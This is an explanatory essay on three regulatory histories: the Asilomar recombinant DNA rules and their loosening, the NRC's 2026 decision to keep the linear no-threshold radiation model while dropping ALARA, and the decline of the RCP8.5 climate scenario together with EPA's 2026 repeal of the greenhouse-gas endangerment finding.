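Scientists doing the restricted research also used recombinant DNA to discover that stretches of DNA called introns interrupt many animal genes. Animal cells remove the introns before they make a protein, but bacteria generally can't. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore less likely to make a bacterium produce something dangerous than the scientists at Asilomar had feared.

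Tumour viruses needed a separate test. The NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin and their colleagues chose polyoma, which infects mice easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents. Working in a P4 laboratory, they put the virus's complete DNA into plasmids in weakened K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, then looked for antibodies that would reveal a polyoma infection, but found none. The viral DNA did infect mice when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it by itself, which showed that the DNA still worked and the bacteria had failed to deliver it.

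Another version of the experiment was less reassuring. The team used a virus that infects bacteria to carry two copies of the polyoma DNA joined end to end, which allows a complete viral genome to break free. Injecting this material infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself does. Critics replied, correctly, that gene splicing had given the virus a new way into an animal. But the fear in 1974 was that gut bacteria would spread cancer from person to person, and the experiments made that much less plausible, although they could not rule out danger from every virus or every host.

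### How NIH relaxed the rules

The Asilomar statement had called for regular revision, but the 1976 guidelines, unlike the later ozone treaty, had no clear procedure for it. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, thinks the lack of a procedure was a bigger problem than the strictness of the rules. In his foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, he suggests that any proposal to change the guidelines may have looked like an attempt to break them. The Federation of American Scientists had reported that supporters of the guidelines feared the rules would become regulations that were difficult to amend.

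The committee began drafting weaker rules in the spring of 1977, but the rules did not take effect until 22 December 1978. In between, NIH mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people, received 170 responses and held a public hearing. The new rules lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones. They also enlarged the committee, which had begun as 14 scientists, to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

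NIH also added the missing procedure for changing the guidelines. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH would publish for comment before the committee voted on it in an open meeting. NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months, exempting more experiments and requiring fewer approvals in advance. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's organisers supported proposals to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public.

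NIH began to relax the rules without waiting for proof that the research was safe. The experts at Falmouth had relied largely on what they knew about infectious disease, and Rowe and Martin published their results only in 1979. Later experiments supported changes that were already under way.

### Why Congress passed no law

Because the guidelines did not bind private companies, members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission, with a majority of non-scientists, to license laboratories. His bill included fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A milder House bill would have extended NIH's safety requirements to all recombinant DNA work for two years, Zimmerman told a House subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act*.

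None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber, which Talbot attributes to great disagreement over their provisions. One dispute was over whether federal law should override stricter local rules. Harvard lobbied for an override and, according to The Harvard Crimson, withdrew its support for the House bill when an amendment softened the language on federal standards. The scientists who had raised the alarm also fought the bills. By October 1977 Berg thought the evidence no longer supported his original fear. In a letter to a senator, Berg (1979) declared himself "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to legislation at any level of government.

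The mistake was easier to correct because the bills failed. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a permanent statute, NIH could not have changed them every few months. The House bill would have done less damage because it would have expired after two years. Without a law, companies could submit to NIH's oversight voluntarily, and 51 had registered their safety committees by 1983.

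Some local governments did pass laws. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the council stopped the higher-containment work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research under NIH's rules with a few additions.

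### Was the alarm a mistake?

Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. He was right about the hazard, and the strictest rules for K-12 were close to a regulatory false positive, a rule adopted against a suspected risk that later evidence shows did not exist. That does not settle whether the rules were a mistake in 1975, and Grace notes that scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better. Many of those who urged caution probably thought an accident unlikely, but even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a temporary delay.

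Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee delayed the research by two or three years at most. The rules also improved general laboratory safety, which was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. Safety had deteriorated as chemists with little training in handling microbes entered the field, and many researchers still sucked up liquid cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them.

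It is less certain whether the rules would have prevented a real disaster. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month until new precautions halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions prevent half the harm if the organism causes only a stomach ache, but they just delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape could destroy civilisation.

Defenders of Asilomar also argue that it won the public's trust. The National Library of Medicine says the scientists' caution did much to calm fears. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston enabled the biotechnology industry to operate there, and the area now has the world's densest cluster of such companies. This benefit is hard to separate from the harm the scientists did by first alarming people. Distillations says the controversy became a national debate only after journalists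 reported on the conference, and Fredrickson recalls about five years of recrimination. Still, the dispute might have been worse if outsiders had discovered the possible danger first.

Other critics object because the organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), wrote that they discussed "the means, not the ends". The organisers' motives were also mixed. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology.

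A narrow agenda probably helped the meeting reach agreement in less than four days. Governments also had another forum for weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union secretly broke that treaty, and containment rules don't stop someone who wants to release an organism. The objection about commerce is also strong, because companies were soon making insulin and growth hormone in bacteria, and the meeting had left no plan for deciding who should control or profit from such products.

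### Opposition to genetically modified crops

Asilomar might also have done harm later if it taught people to fear genetic engineering and so fed opposition to genetically modified crops. The connection is plausible because the 1975 statement warned of possible "serious problems" from large-scale use in agriculture, and NIH's rules treated gene splicing as a category needing special oversight. In 1990 the European Community adopted separate directives on the contained use of genetically modified organisms and on their release into the environment.

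The evidence that Asilomar caused the opposition is weak, however. Farmers began planting these crops widely only in the mid-1990s, long after the laboratory controversy had faded. Opposition was stronger in Europe than in the United States, where the 1970s debate had been especially intense. Insulin from engineered microbes provoked no comparable resistance. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, gives this insulin as a reason to be grateful for Asilomar. Patients could see how it helped them, while shoppers saw little benefit from modified crops.

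Opponents of genetically modified crops tend to criticise Asilomar as too lenient. GMWatch, which campaigns against the crops, presents it as a failure of self-regulation, and Inf'OGM (2025) worries about how much influence private companies now have over biotechnology. The 1975 meeting may have given such groups a grievance, but they had other reasons to distrust the industry.

### The 2025 anniversary meeting

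About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for a summit on the future of biotechnology. The organisers widened the agenda to include biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms and the combination of AI with biotechnology, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. They also invited social scientists, artists, journalists and campaigners. In effect, they accepted the complaint that the original meeting had been too narrow, but kept that meeting's premise that a gathering of experts can usefully propose how to govern a technology.

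The participants published 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. They did not try to repeat the single statement of 1975. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as authors or endorsers. That is about a tenth of those who attended, so an entreaty did not need majority support to be published.

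GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that critics issued an open statement during the summit challenging the democratic legitimacy of any policy it might propose. One participant complained that most of the others worked in biotechnology, much as critics in 1975 had complained that molecular biologists were writing their own rules.

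## Radiation limits and the claim that no dose is safe

A few years of experiments showed that gene splicing was safer than scientists had feared. Scientists have studied radiation for about a century and still cannot say for certain whether very small doses cause cancer, but regulators assume they do. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and many other uses of radioactive material, reviewed this assumption and kept it. The NRC also proposed to delete the best-known rule based on the assumption.

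### The linear no-threshold model

Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, and no dose is free of risk:

excess risk = coefficient × dose

Scientists measure dose in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. American regulators use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, uses a coefficient of about 5% per sievert for fatal cancer. A person who receives 1 millisievert, or 100 millirem, therefore runs an extra risk of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If a million people each receive that dose, the coefficient implies 50 extra deaths.

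Researchers could not detect those 50 deaths, because cancer kills about 200,000 in every million Americans anyway, and that number typically varies by about 400 in either direction by chance. For the expected effect of 1 millisievert to be twice as large as the chance variation, they would have to compare more than 500 million exposed people with as many unexposed ones. At 100 millisieverts, about 50,000 in each group would be enough, because the number needed falls with the square of the dose. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could hide the effect or create a false one.

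Estimates of the risk therefore come mainly from people who received larger doses, above all the survivors of the atomic bombs. Their cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose above about 100 millisieverts, but the evidence is unclear below that. There may be a threshold below which radiation adds no risk. Small doses might even be good for people, as supporters of "hormesis" believe.

Critics of LNT point out that cells repair damaged DNA. In *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, the nuclear advocate Devanney calls the model "biological nonsense" for ignoring this. But repair would have to be perfect to create a threshold. NRC staff argued in 2012 that cells' defences are efficient but that damage can get past them. The NRC also cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold is no higher than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), a fifth of the annual limit for American nuclear workers.

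Studies of nuclear workers test the model more directly, because the workers received small doses over many years. The International Nuclear Workers Study, which followed about 310,000 people in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). For the radiation most of these workers received, a gray is about equal to a sievert. Restricting the analysis to doses below 100 milligray roughly doubled the estimate but made it less precise. This is evidence against a high threshold, though it cannot rule out one at a few millisieverts.

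*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that early results from the American Million Person Study also support a linear relationship for some cancers. The study is short of money. *NRC Mulls Changes to Radiation Safety Requirements* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Craig Little of the Health Physics Society thinks $5–10 million would complete it.

### From fruit flies to fallout

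The idea that no dose of radiation is safe began in the study of heredity rather than cancer. In 1927 the American geneticist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. Later experiments suggested that the number of mutations was proportional to the dose. When Muller accepted the Nobel Prize in 1946, he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold dose".

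In 1956 a panel of geneticists at the US National Academy of Sciences, including Muller, advised that any radiation reaching the reproductive organs would harm future generations. They thought the harm depended on the total dose, no matter how slowly a person received it.

By then the public was worried about fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and winds were spreading smaller amounts of radioactive material around the world. The chemist Linus Pauling used the linear assumption to argue that the tests would kill or injure many thousands of people. The physicist Edward Teller replied that such small doses might do no harm at all.

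Both sides could cite accurate figures. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation later estimated that the average annual dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts. Under LNT, that dose gives each person about a 1 in 180,000 risk of death, which sounds trivial but amounts to nearly 18,000 deaths in a world population of 3.2 billion. The ICRP now advises against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses in this way, because the uncertainty is too large.

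In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy had told Americans that the danger to children's health was "not a statistical issue". He also wanted to slow the arms race and keep other countries from getting the bomb, so the treaty would have been worth signing even if Teller had been right about fallout.

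The linear assumption also led radiation regulators to a more lasting conclusion, that staying under a legal limit is not enough if every dose carries some risk. In 1959 the ICRP advised keeping doses "as low as practicable", and American regulators adopted the idea in 1971. It became known as ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable". A plant that meets the limits must still reduce doses where it reasonably can, for example by adding shielding or shortening the time workers spend near a source.

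When the NRC last overhauled its standards, in 1991, it acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer. It adopted LNT as a matter of policy because there was no convincing evidence of a threshold.

### Calabrese's charge and the replies

The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, a leading proponent of hormesis, argues that LNT began with deception. A few weeks before his Nobel lecture, Muller received a manuscript describing an experiment by Ernst Caspari, who irradiated fruit flies slowly over three weeks and found no clear increase in mutations. Calabrese accuses Muller of concealing evidence for a threshold, and the 1956 panel of hiding how widely its members' estimates of genetic damage differed.

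Muller knew about Caspari's result, and his lecture sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. But he had written privately that the experiment needed repeating, which is a normal response to one surprising result. The Academy's president, Ralph Cicerone, rejected the charge that the Academy had misled anyone. The physicist Jan Beyea replied in 2016 that later Academy panels had reached their own conclusions from data on mice and people, and that American regulators would probably have adopted LNT in the 1950s without the 1956 report.

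Beyea's point about the later panels matters most for policy. If Calabrese is right, he has discredited Muller and perhaps a committee, but today's risk coefficient comes from data on atomic bomb survivors, whom Muller never studied.

Parts of the early argument were wrong. Experiments on mice soon showed that a dose causes fewer mutations when it is given slowly, and studies of atomic bomb survivors' children have found no clear increase in inherited disease. For slow exposure, the ICRP halves the risk per unit of dose that it infers from the survivors. Cancer has replaced inherited harm as the main reason for the limits, somewhat as germ theory provided a better reason for London's sewers.

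### What the rules achieved and what they cost

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks ALARA was good policy. He concedes that it may be imperfect but credits it with reducing exposure to very low levels, according to Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*. EPA also found low doses when it studied radioactive air emissions from 412 licensed facilities. Most exposed nobody to more than 1 millirem a year, and none exposed anyone to more than 10.

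The limits alone would not have achieved this. A worker may receive 5 rem a year. By the ICRP's coefficient, 40 years at that level would add 10 percentage points to the worker's risk of dying of cancer. The epidemiologist David Richardson puts the extra lifetime risk of getting cancer at 20% (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). American workplace regulators treat an exposure that kills one worker in 1,000 as a significant risk.

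Critics blame LNT and ALARA for making nuclear power expensive. C3 News Mag's *The Department of Energy Takes on ALARA* argues that outdated radiation standards imposed unnecessary costs, slowed innovation and reinforced public fear. If that is true, the rules may have caused deaths, because utilities that didn't build reactors often burned coal, which emits deadly fine particles.

The evidence that ALARA imposes large direct costs is weak. The NRC expects that dropping it and relaxing several related rules would save the industry $9.53 million a year. That is roughly $100,000 a year for each of about 95 American power reactors, while a new plant can cost more than $30 billion. Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the savings could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses.

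That estimate may miss savings on reactors nobody has designed yet. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, says that without ALARA, companies could build reactors with less concrete shielding and have staff work longer shifts (NPR, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, 2026). The claim that fear of small doses held back the whole industry is harder to test, because construction delays and competition from cheap gas also hurt nuclear projects.

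### Executive Order 14300 and the Energy Department

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He wanted to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050, and he blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks without regard to the cost. The order calls LNT and ALARA "flawed" and says the NRC's safety models "lack sound scientific basis". Trump told the commission to reconsider both and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses that would set the limit of what a plant has to do. He gave it nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them.

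The Department of Energy acted first, although the order did not direct it to change its own radiation rules. The department was overseeing a programme that aimed to have three experimental reactors running by 4 July 2026. In July 2025 its Idaho National Laboratory recommended eliminating all ALARA requirements. NPR found that, as early as August, officials had begun removing ALARA from the internal orders that govern these reactors. The department can change such orders without public comment, and it shared the new versions with the companies before the public saw them.

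Energy Secretary Chris Wright initialled a memo approving the end of ALARA on 9 January 2026. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the memo rated the change's urgency as "high" for the companies in the pilot programmes. A week later a spokesperson denied that the department had removed or modified the ALARA standards (Exchange Monitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*). The department told NPR that the standards "have not changed", although the orders no longer included ALARA. It later published the orders and said it was still evaluating what changes were needed.

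Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office under President Biden, agrees that companies have often applied ALARA too strictly and that the principle is worth reconsidering. Her main objection was to the secrecy, because public distrust has long been an obstacle to nuclear power. In Nuclear News' *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), she also argues that people accept radiation in medicine and energy because they trust experts to err on the side of caution. She thinks weakening the rules without new evidence would damage that trust and would not speed up construction.

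### The NRC keeps the model and drops the rule

The NRC's proposal, released on 1 July 2026, contradicted the president's order on the main scientific question. The commission concluded that LNT was still the most appropriate model for radiation protection and that no alternative was ready for use. It also rejected a purely determinate system, because scientists have not agreed on any dose below which cancer risk disappears.

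The NRC nevertheless proposed to remove every reference to ALARA from its regulations. It argues that "reasonably" has lost its meaning in practice because licensees fear penalties for any dose they could have reduced, so they keep reducing doses "without a reasonable stopping point". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour and a second rule requiring people to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable.

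In place of ALARA, the NRC proposed a "graded approach", in which a plant's duties increase as doses pass fixed levels.

| Expected dose per year | What the NRC proposed |
|---|---|
| Workers, above 100 millirem | Radiation training, as now |
| Workers, above 500 millirem | Monitoring of each worker's dose, as now |
| Workers, above the 5 rem limit | Allowed in special cases, up to 10 rem in one year and 25 rem over five |
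| Public, below 25 millirem | No need to analyse further reductions |
| Public, 25 to 100 millirem | Compare the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit |
| Public, above the 100 millirem limit | Allowed only if the NRC approves a higher limit for that case |

Nieh said that the dose limits "remain unchanged" (NRC (2026)). That is true of the basic limits, but the exceptions in the table would become easier to get. The NRC would also raise its constraint on radioactive releases from 10 to 25 millirem a year. It calculates that 70 years of exposure at the new level would add about 0.09% to a person's risk of fatal cancer, compared with about 0.04% at the current level.

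A plant could use the NRC's figure of $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or half a rem to each of two people. Shielding that spared 20 workers half a rem each would save 10 person-rem, so the plant could decline to install it if it cost more than $52,000. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, the figure values each death avoided at about $10 million. The NRC derived the $5,200 by multiplying the value of a statistical life by a cancer risk coefficient, so its replacement for ALARA still depends on the linear model.

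Keeping LNT while dropping ALARA is therefore less contradictory than it looks. The model estimates the size of a risk but not how much to spend reducing it, and a fixed price sets that amount more clearly than the word "reasonable" does. The exemption for public doses below 25 millirem is harder to defend. If a plant exposed 1,000 people to 20 millirem each per year, the total would be 20 person-rem, and at the NRC's own price, preventing that exposure would be worth up to $104,000 a year. Under the proposed guidance, the plant would not need to consider preventing it.

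The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, has long complained that ALARA came to mean minimising doses in practice, whatever the cost. But it asked regulators to apply the principle as originally intended, by balancing costs against benefits, which is a milder change than deleting it. The NRC considered clarifying ALARA but decided that this would not solve the problem for long.

The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the decision to keep LNT and opposed nearly everything else. In its statement *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), it says there is "no technical or practical basis" for the change and expects companies to save money by cutting back on protection. The NRC replies, correctly, that plants may keep their current programmes, but it does not explain why they would keep paying for precautions the law no longer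 required.

Health physicists were divided. Emily Caffrey of the University of Alabama at Birmingham said in January that ALARA cost the industry money but had not been "incredibly problematic". By August she was comfortable with replacing it with numbers. Nicole Martinez of Clemson University liked the graded approach but thought that workers should be monitored individually from 100 millirem, and that the NRC should not extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose. Bahadori noted that very low releases make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants are making their neighbours ill.

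Keeping LNT also helps the proposal legally, since an agency has to defend a rule on the grounds it gave. The NRC refused petitions to abandon the model in 2021, and little new evidence has appeared since. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, therefore expect the proposal to hold up better in court than one that rejected LNT. The proposal is more vulnerable on ALARA. In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA as requiring only reasonable measures, and it still considers that accurate. Lyman warned in March that the commission had not published the usual technical study behind its changes, which could lead a court to find them arbitrary.

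ALARA was in danger even though LNT, the argument for it, had survived a review by an agency that had been ordered to question it. Opponents of ALARA objected to its cost and to the discretion it gave inspectors, and both objections would stand even if LNT were proved true. The administration also wanted reactors quickly, partly to power data centres for AI. Better evidence on low doses might have strengthened the case for caution but would not have removed any of these reasons for wanting a looser rule.

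The president's deadline for final rules passed on 23 November 2026. In October, the NRC had completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The change lets licence applicants use test data from government reactor programmes (Hale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*). The commission appears not to have issued a final radiation rule by early December. In August, NPR expected that the rule could take effect early in 2027.

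## The worst-case climate scenario and the repeal of the endangerment finding

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept its model of radiation risk while proposing to delete the best-known rule based on it. In February 2026 EPA went further on climate change, repealing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger people, along with all federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. EPA did not dispute the science in its final rule. Opponents of climate policy had spent years attacking RCP8.5, an extreme scenario that some researchers had wrongly presented as the world's likely future. Two months after the repeal, the scientists who design such scenarios called the level of emissions in RCP8.5 implausible.

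### What RCP8.5 assumed

Nobody can forecast how much coal people will burn in 2090, so climate modellers work from scenarios, which combine assumptions about population, energy and land use. In the early 2010s scientists chose four scenarios for use in all climate models and called them representative concentration pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the radiative forcing in 2100, which measures how far human activity has shifted the balance between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. In RCP8.5 the shift is 8.5 watts per square metre, or about 3.5% of the sunlight the planet absorbs.

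To reach that level, the world would have to triple its carbon dioxide emissions by 2100 and burn about five times as much coal. When oil ran out, people would make car fuel from coal. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, estimated that RCP8.5 would warm the world by 4.3°C by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. Warming figures here are relative to the late nineteenth century unless stated otherwise.

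These assumptions looked less far-fetched in 2011. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that world emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, while cleaner energy was still expensive. Even so, the designers of RCP8.5 meant it to be extreme. It stood at about the 90th percentile of published baseline scenarios, which assume that governments do nothing about climate change. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, say that other baselines were just as plausible and that some had total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5.

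Many researchers nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The mistake was also easy to make because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that assumed no climate policy, so readers could take it for a forecast of what would happen without any. Detlef van Vuuren, who has led much of the work on these scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome".

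### The critics and the stress-test defence

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who wanted more action on climate change. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi called the scenario's return to coal "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. In 2019 Ritchie and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argued that business as usual now meant about 3°C of warming. In a 2020 *Nature* article, Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one, and added that climate action was no less urgent as a result.

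The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. was harsher, arguing with Ritchie in 2021 that climate science had failed to correct its own mistake. When the new scenarios appeared in 2026, he announced the news under the title *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*.

Some defenders replied that the world's cumulative emissions still matched RCP8.5. That was a reasonable point in the early 2010s, but annual emissions have since grown much more slowly and have stayed closer to RCP4.5 for a decade.

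A better defence is that RCP8.5 was a stress test. Some dangers appear only at high levels of warming, and engineers and planners need to know about them even if they are unlikely. Warming may also cause soils and oceans to release more greenhouse gases than modellers expect, so the world could reach a high forcing with lower emissions than RCP8.5 assumed. And a strong forcing makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation, much as a large dose of saccharin made tumours easier to detect in rats. These are good reasons to run the scenario, but they don't justify telling people that the world is heading for it.

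### The 2026 revision

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate models. They judge that the highest emissions in the previous set "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and the recent path of emissions. Their new High scenario has emissions as high as they consider plausible and assumes that governments roll back existing policies. They admit that plausibility is a subjective judgement and assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

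The modellers released the final emissions data in September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model. SSP5-8.5, the old top scenario in the table, replaced RCP8.5 in the late 2010s and has the same forcing.

| Scenario | CO₂ emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Old highest (SSP5-8.5) | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
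| New High, with policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| New Medium, with 2025 policies frozen | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| New Very Low | 310 | 1.6°C |
| Old lowest (SSP1-1.9) | about 110 | 1.5°C |

The central figures are very uncertain because it is unclear how strongly the climate will respond. In the High scenario the 5–95% range is 2.6 to 4.4°C, so 4°C of warming this century is still possible even with half the emissions of the old top scenario. In the Medium scenario there is a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150. The revision also removed the most optimistic scenarios, because emissions did not fall in the 2020s as they did in the old lowest scenario. Warming passes 1.5°C at least temporarily in every new scenario.

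Researchers disagree about how much of the drop in the worst-case scenario is an achievement. Chris Smith, one of the paper's authors, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by curbing emissions. Others object that it was never plausible, so nobody deserves credit for avoiding it.

Hausfather and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The old top scenario is about 1.7°C warmer than the path that current policies imply. But the average baseline in the research literature led to about 3.5°C of warming, which is only about 0.7°C above the current path. By this estimate, about 40% of the apparent improvement is real, and the rest comes from having started with an extreme case.

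That split is rough, because nobody can observe what would have happened if governments had done nothing. Many of the baselines date from after 2011 and already include some of the fall in clean energy prices, so the real progress may be slightly larger. Climate Action Tracker, which estimates the effect of current policies, lowered its warming projection from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

It is even harder to divide the credit between policy and cheap renewables, because policy helped make renewables cheap. Germany and Japan subsidised solar panels in the 1990s and 2000s, when they were expensive, and China later invested heavily in making them.

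### What the endangerment finding rested on

The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit a pollutant from new vehicles if it adds to air pollution that the agency can reasonably expect to harm people's health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act and that EPA had to decide whether they met this test. *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), an account by the law firm Jones Day, describes the 2009 finding as a direct result of that decision.

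EPA issued the finding in December 2009. It covered six greenhouse gases. According to the legislative news site Legis1, it cited risks including higher temperatures, worse air quality, extreme weather, and damage to farming, water supplies and ecosystems. The finding did not itself limit emissions, but EPA could not regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles without it. The agency issued its first vehicle standards in 2010.

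EPA relied mainly on published assessments by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council. As evidence that people were warming the planet, it cited the basic physics of greenhouse gases, records of past climates, and computer models. It also relied on changes scientists had already measured. Only its projections of future harm depended on emissions scenarios.

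RCP8.5 did not exist in 2009, so the finding cannot have relied on it. But the finding could still have reflected the same exaggeration, because the IPCC's 2007 report had its own extreme scenario, A1FI. Hausfather calculates that A1FI would produce 4.6°C of warming by 2100, close to the 4.9°C he gets for RCP8.5 with the same model.

The IPCC's best estimates in 2007 ranged from 1.8 to 4.0°C of warming above the level of the late twentieth century. Even the lowest figure was more than twice the warming of the previous hundred years. EPA had to show only that it could reasonably anticipate harm, and a moderate scenario was enough for that. A federal appeals court upheld the endangerment finding in 2012. If EPA repeated the analysis with the 2026 scenarios, it could ignore the High scenario and still cite 2.9°C of warming under current policies.

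### How the repeal lost its scientific argument

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump told EPA to review whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, announced in March that he intended to undo it.

The administration brought RCP8.5 into its case against climate science through a separate order. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump term that urged EPA to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5". On 23 May 2025, the same day as his order on radiation limits, Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science, because the scenario assumed that people would burn more coal than they could recover. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi had made much the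 same criticism eight years earlier. The order also set a rule that is sensible whatever the motive for it, requiring agencies to be open about the "likelihood of scenarios used" (Bergeson & Campbell, *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*).

The administration attacked the finding directly that summer. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked five scientists known for dissenting from mainstream climate research to write a critical review. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that, according to emails, the scientists' task was to supply EPA with a scientific record for the repeal. EPA's proposal, published on 1 August, drew on their report. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Climate Brief* (2026) reports that EPA argued that many of the assumptions behind the 2009 finding were "unduly pessimistic", that the agency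 had ignored the benefits of a warmer climate, and that the projections were very uncertain.

In a 135-page response, the National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. They warned of a future in which "today's extremes become tomorrow's norms". A federal court also ruled that the administration had broken the law when it formed the group of five, which the Energy Department disbanded.

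EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule, which it announced on 12 February 2026. It said in a footnote that it would not rely on the Energy Department's report, and it called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation, not scientific analysis". Zeldin still had "concerns" about the science behind the 2009 finding, but he did not use them to justify the rule.

Instead, EPA offered three readings of the Clean Air Act. The first is that "air pollution" means pollution with local or regional effects, which would exclude gases that spread around the world. The second is that EPA may issue an endangerment finding only together with the standards that follow from it, so that it has to consider their cost. The third is that EPA cannot judge the danger of climate change separately from the contribution of the vehicles it wants to regulate, and that new American vehicles add too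 little to matter. The third argument could be made about almost any one industry in any one country, since its emissions would look small beside the world's.

EPA maintains that each reading alone is enough to support the repeal. In case courts reject all three, it also argues that regulating vehicles would be futile because doing so would barely change the global temperature. EPA is deliberately giving several independent reasons for the repeal, although the third reading and the futility argument share the premise that small contributions do not count.

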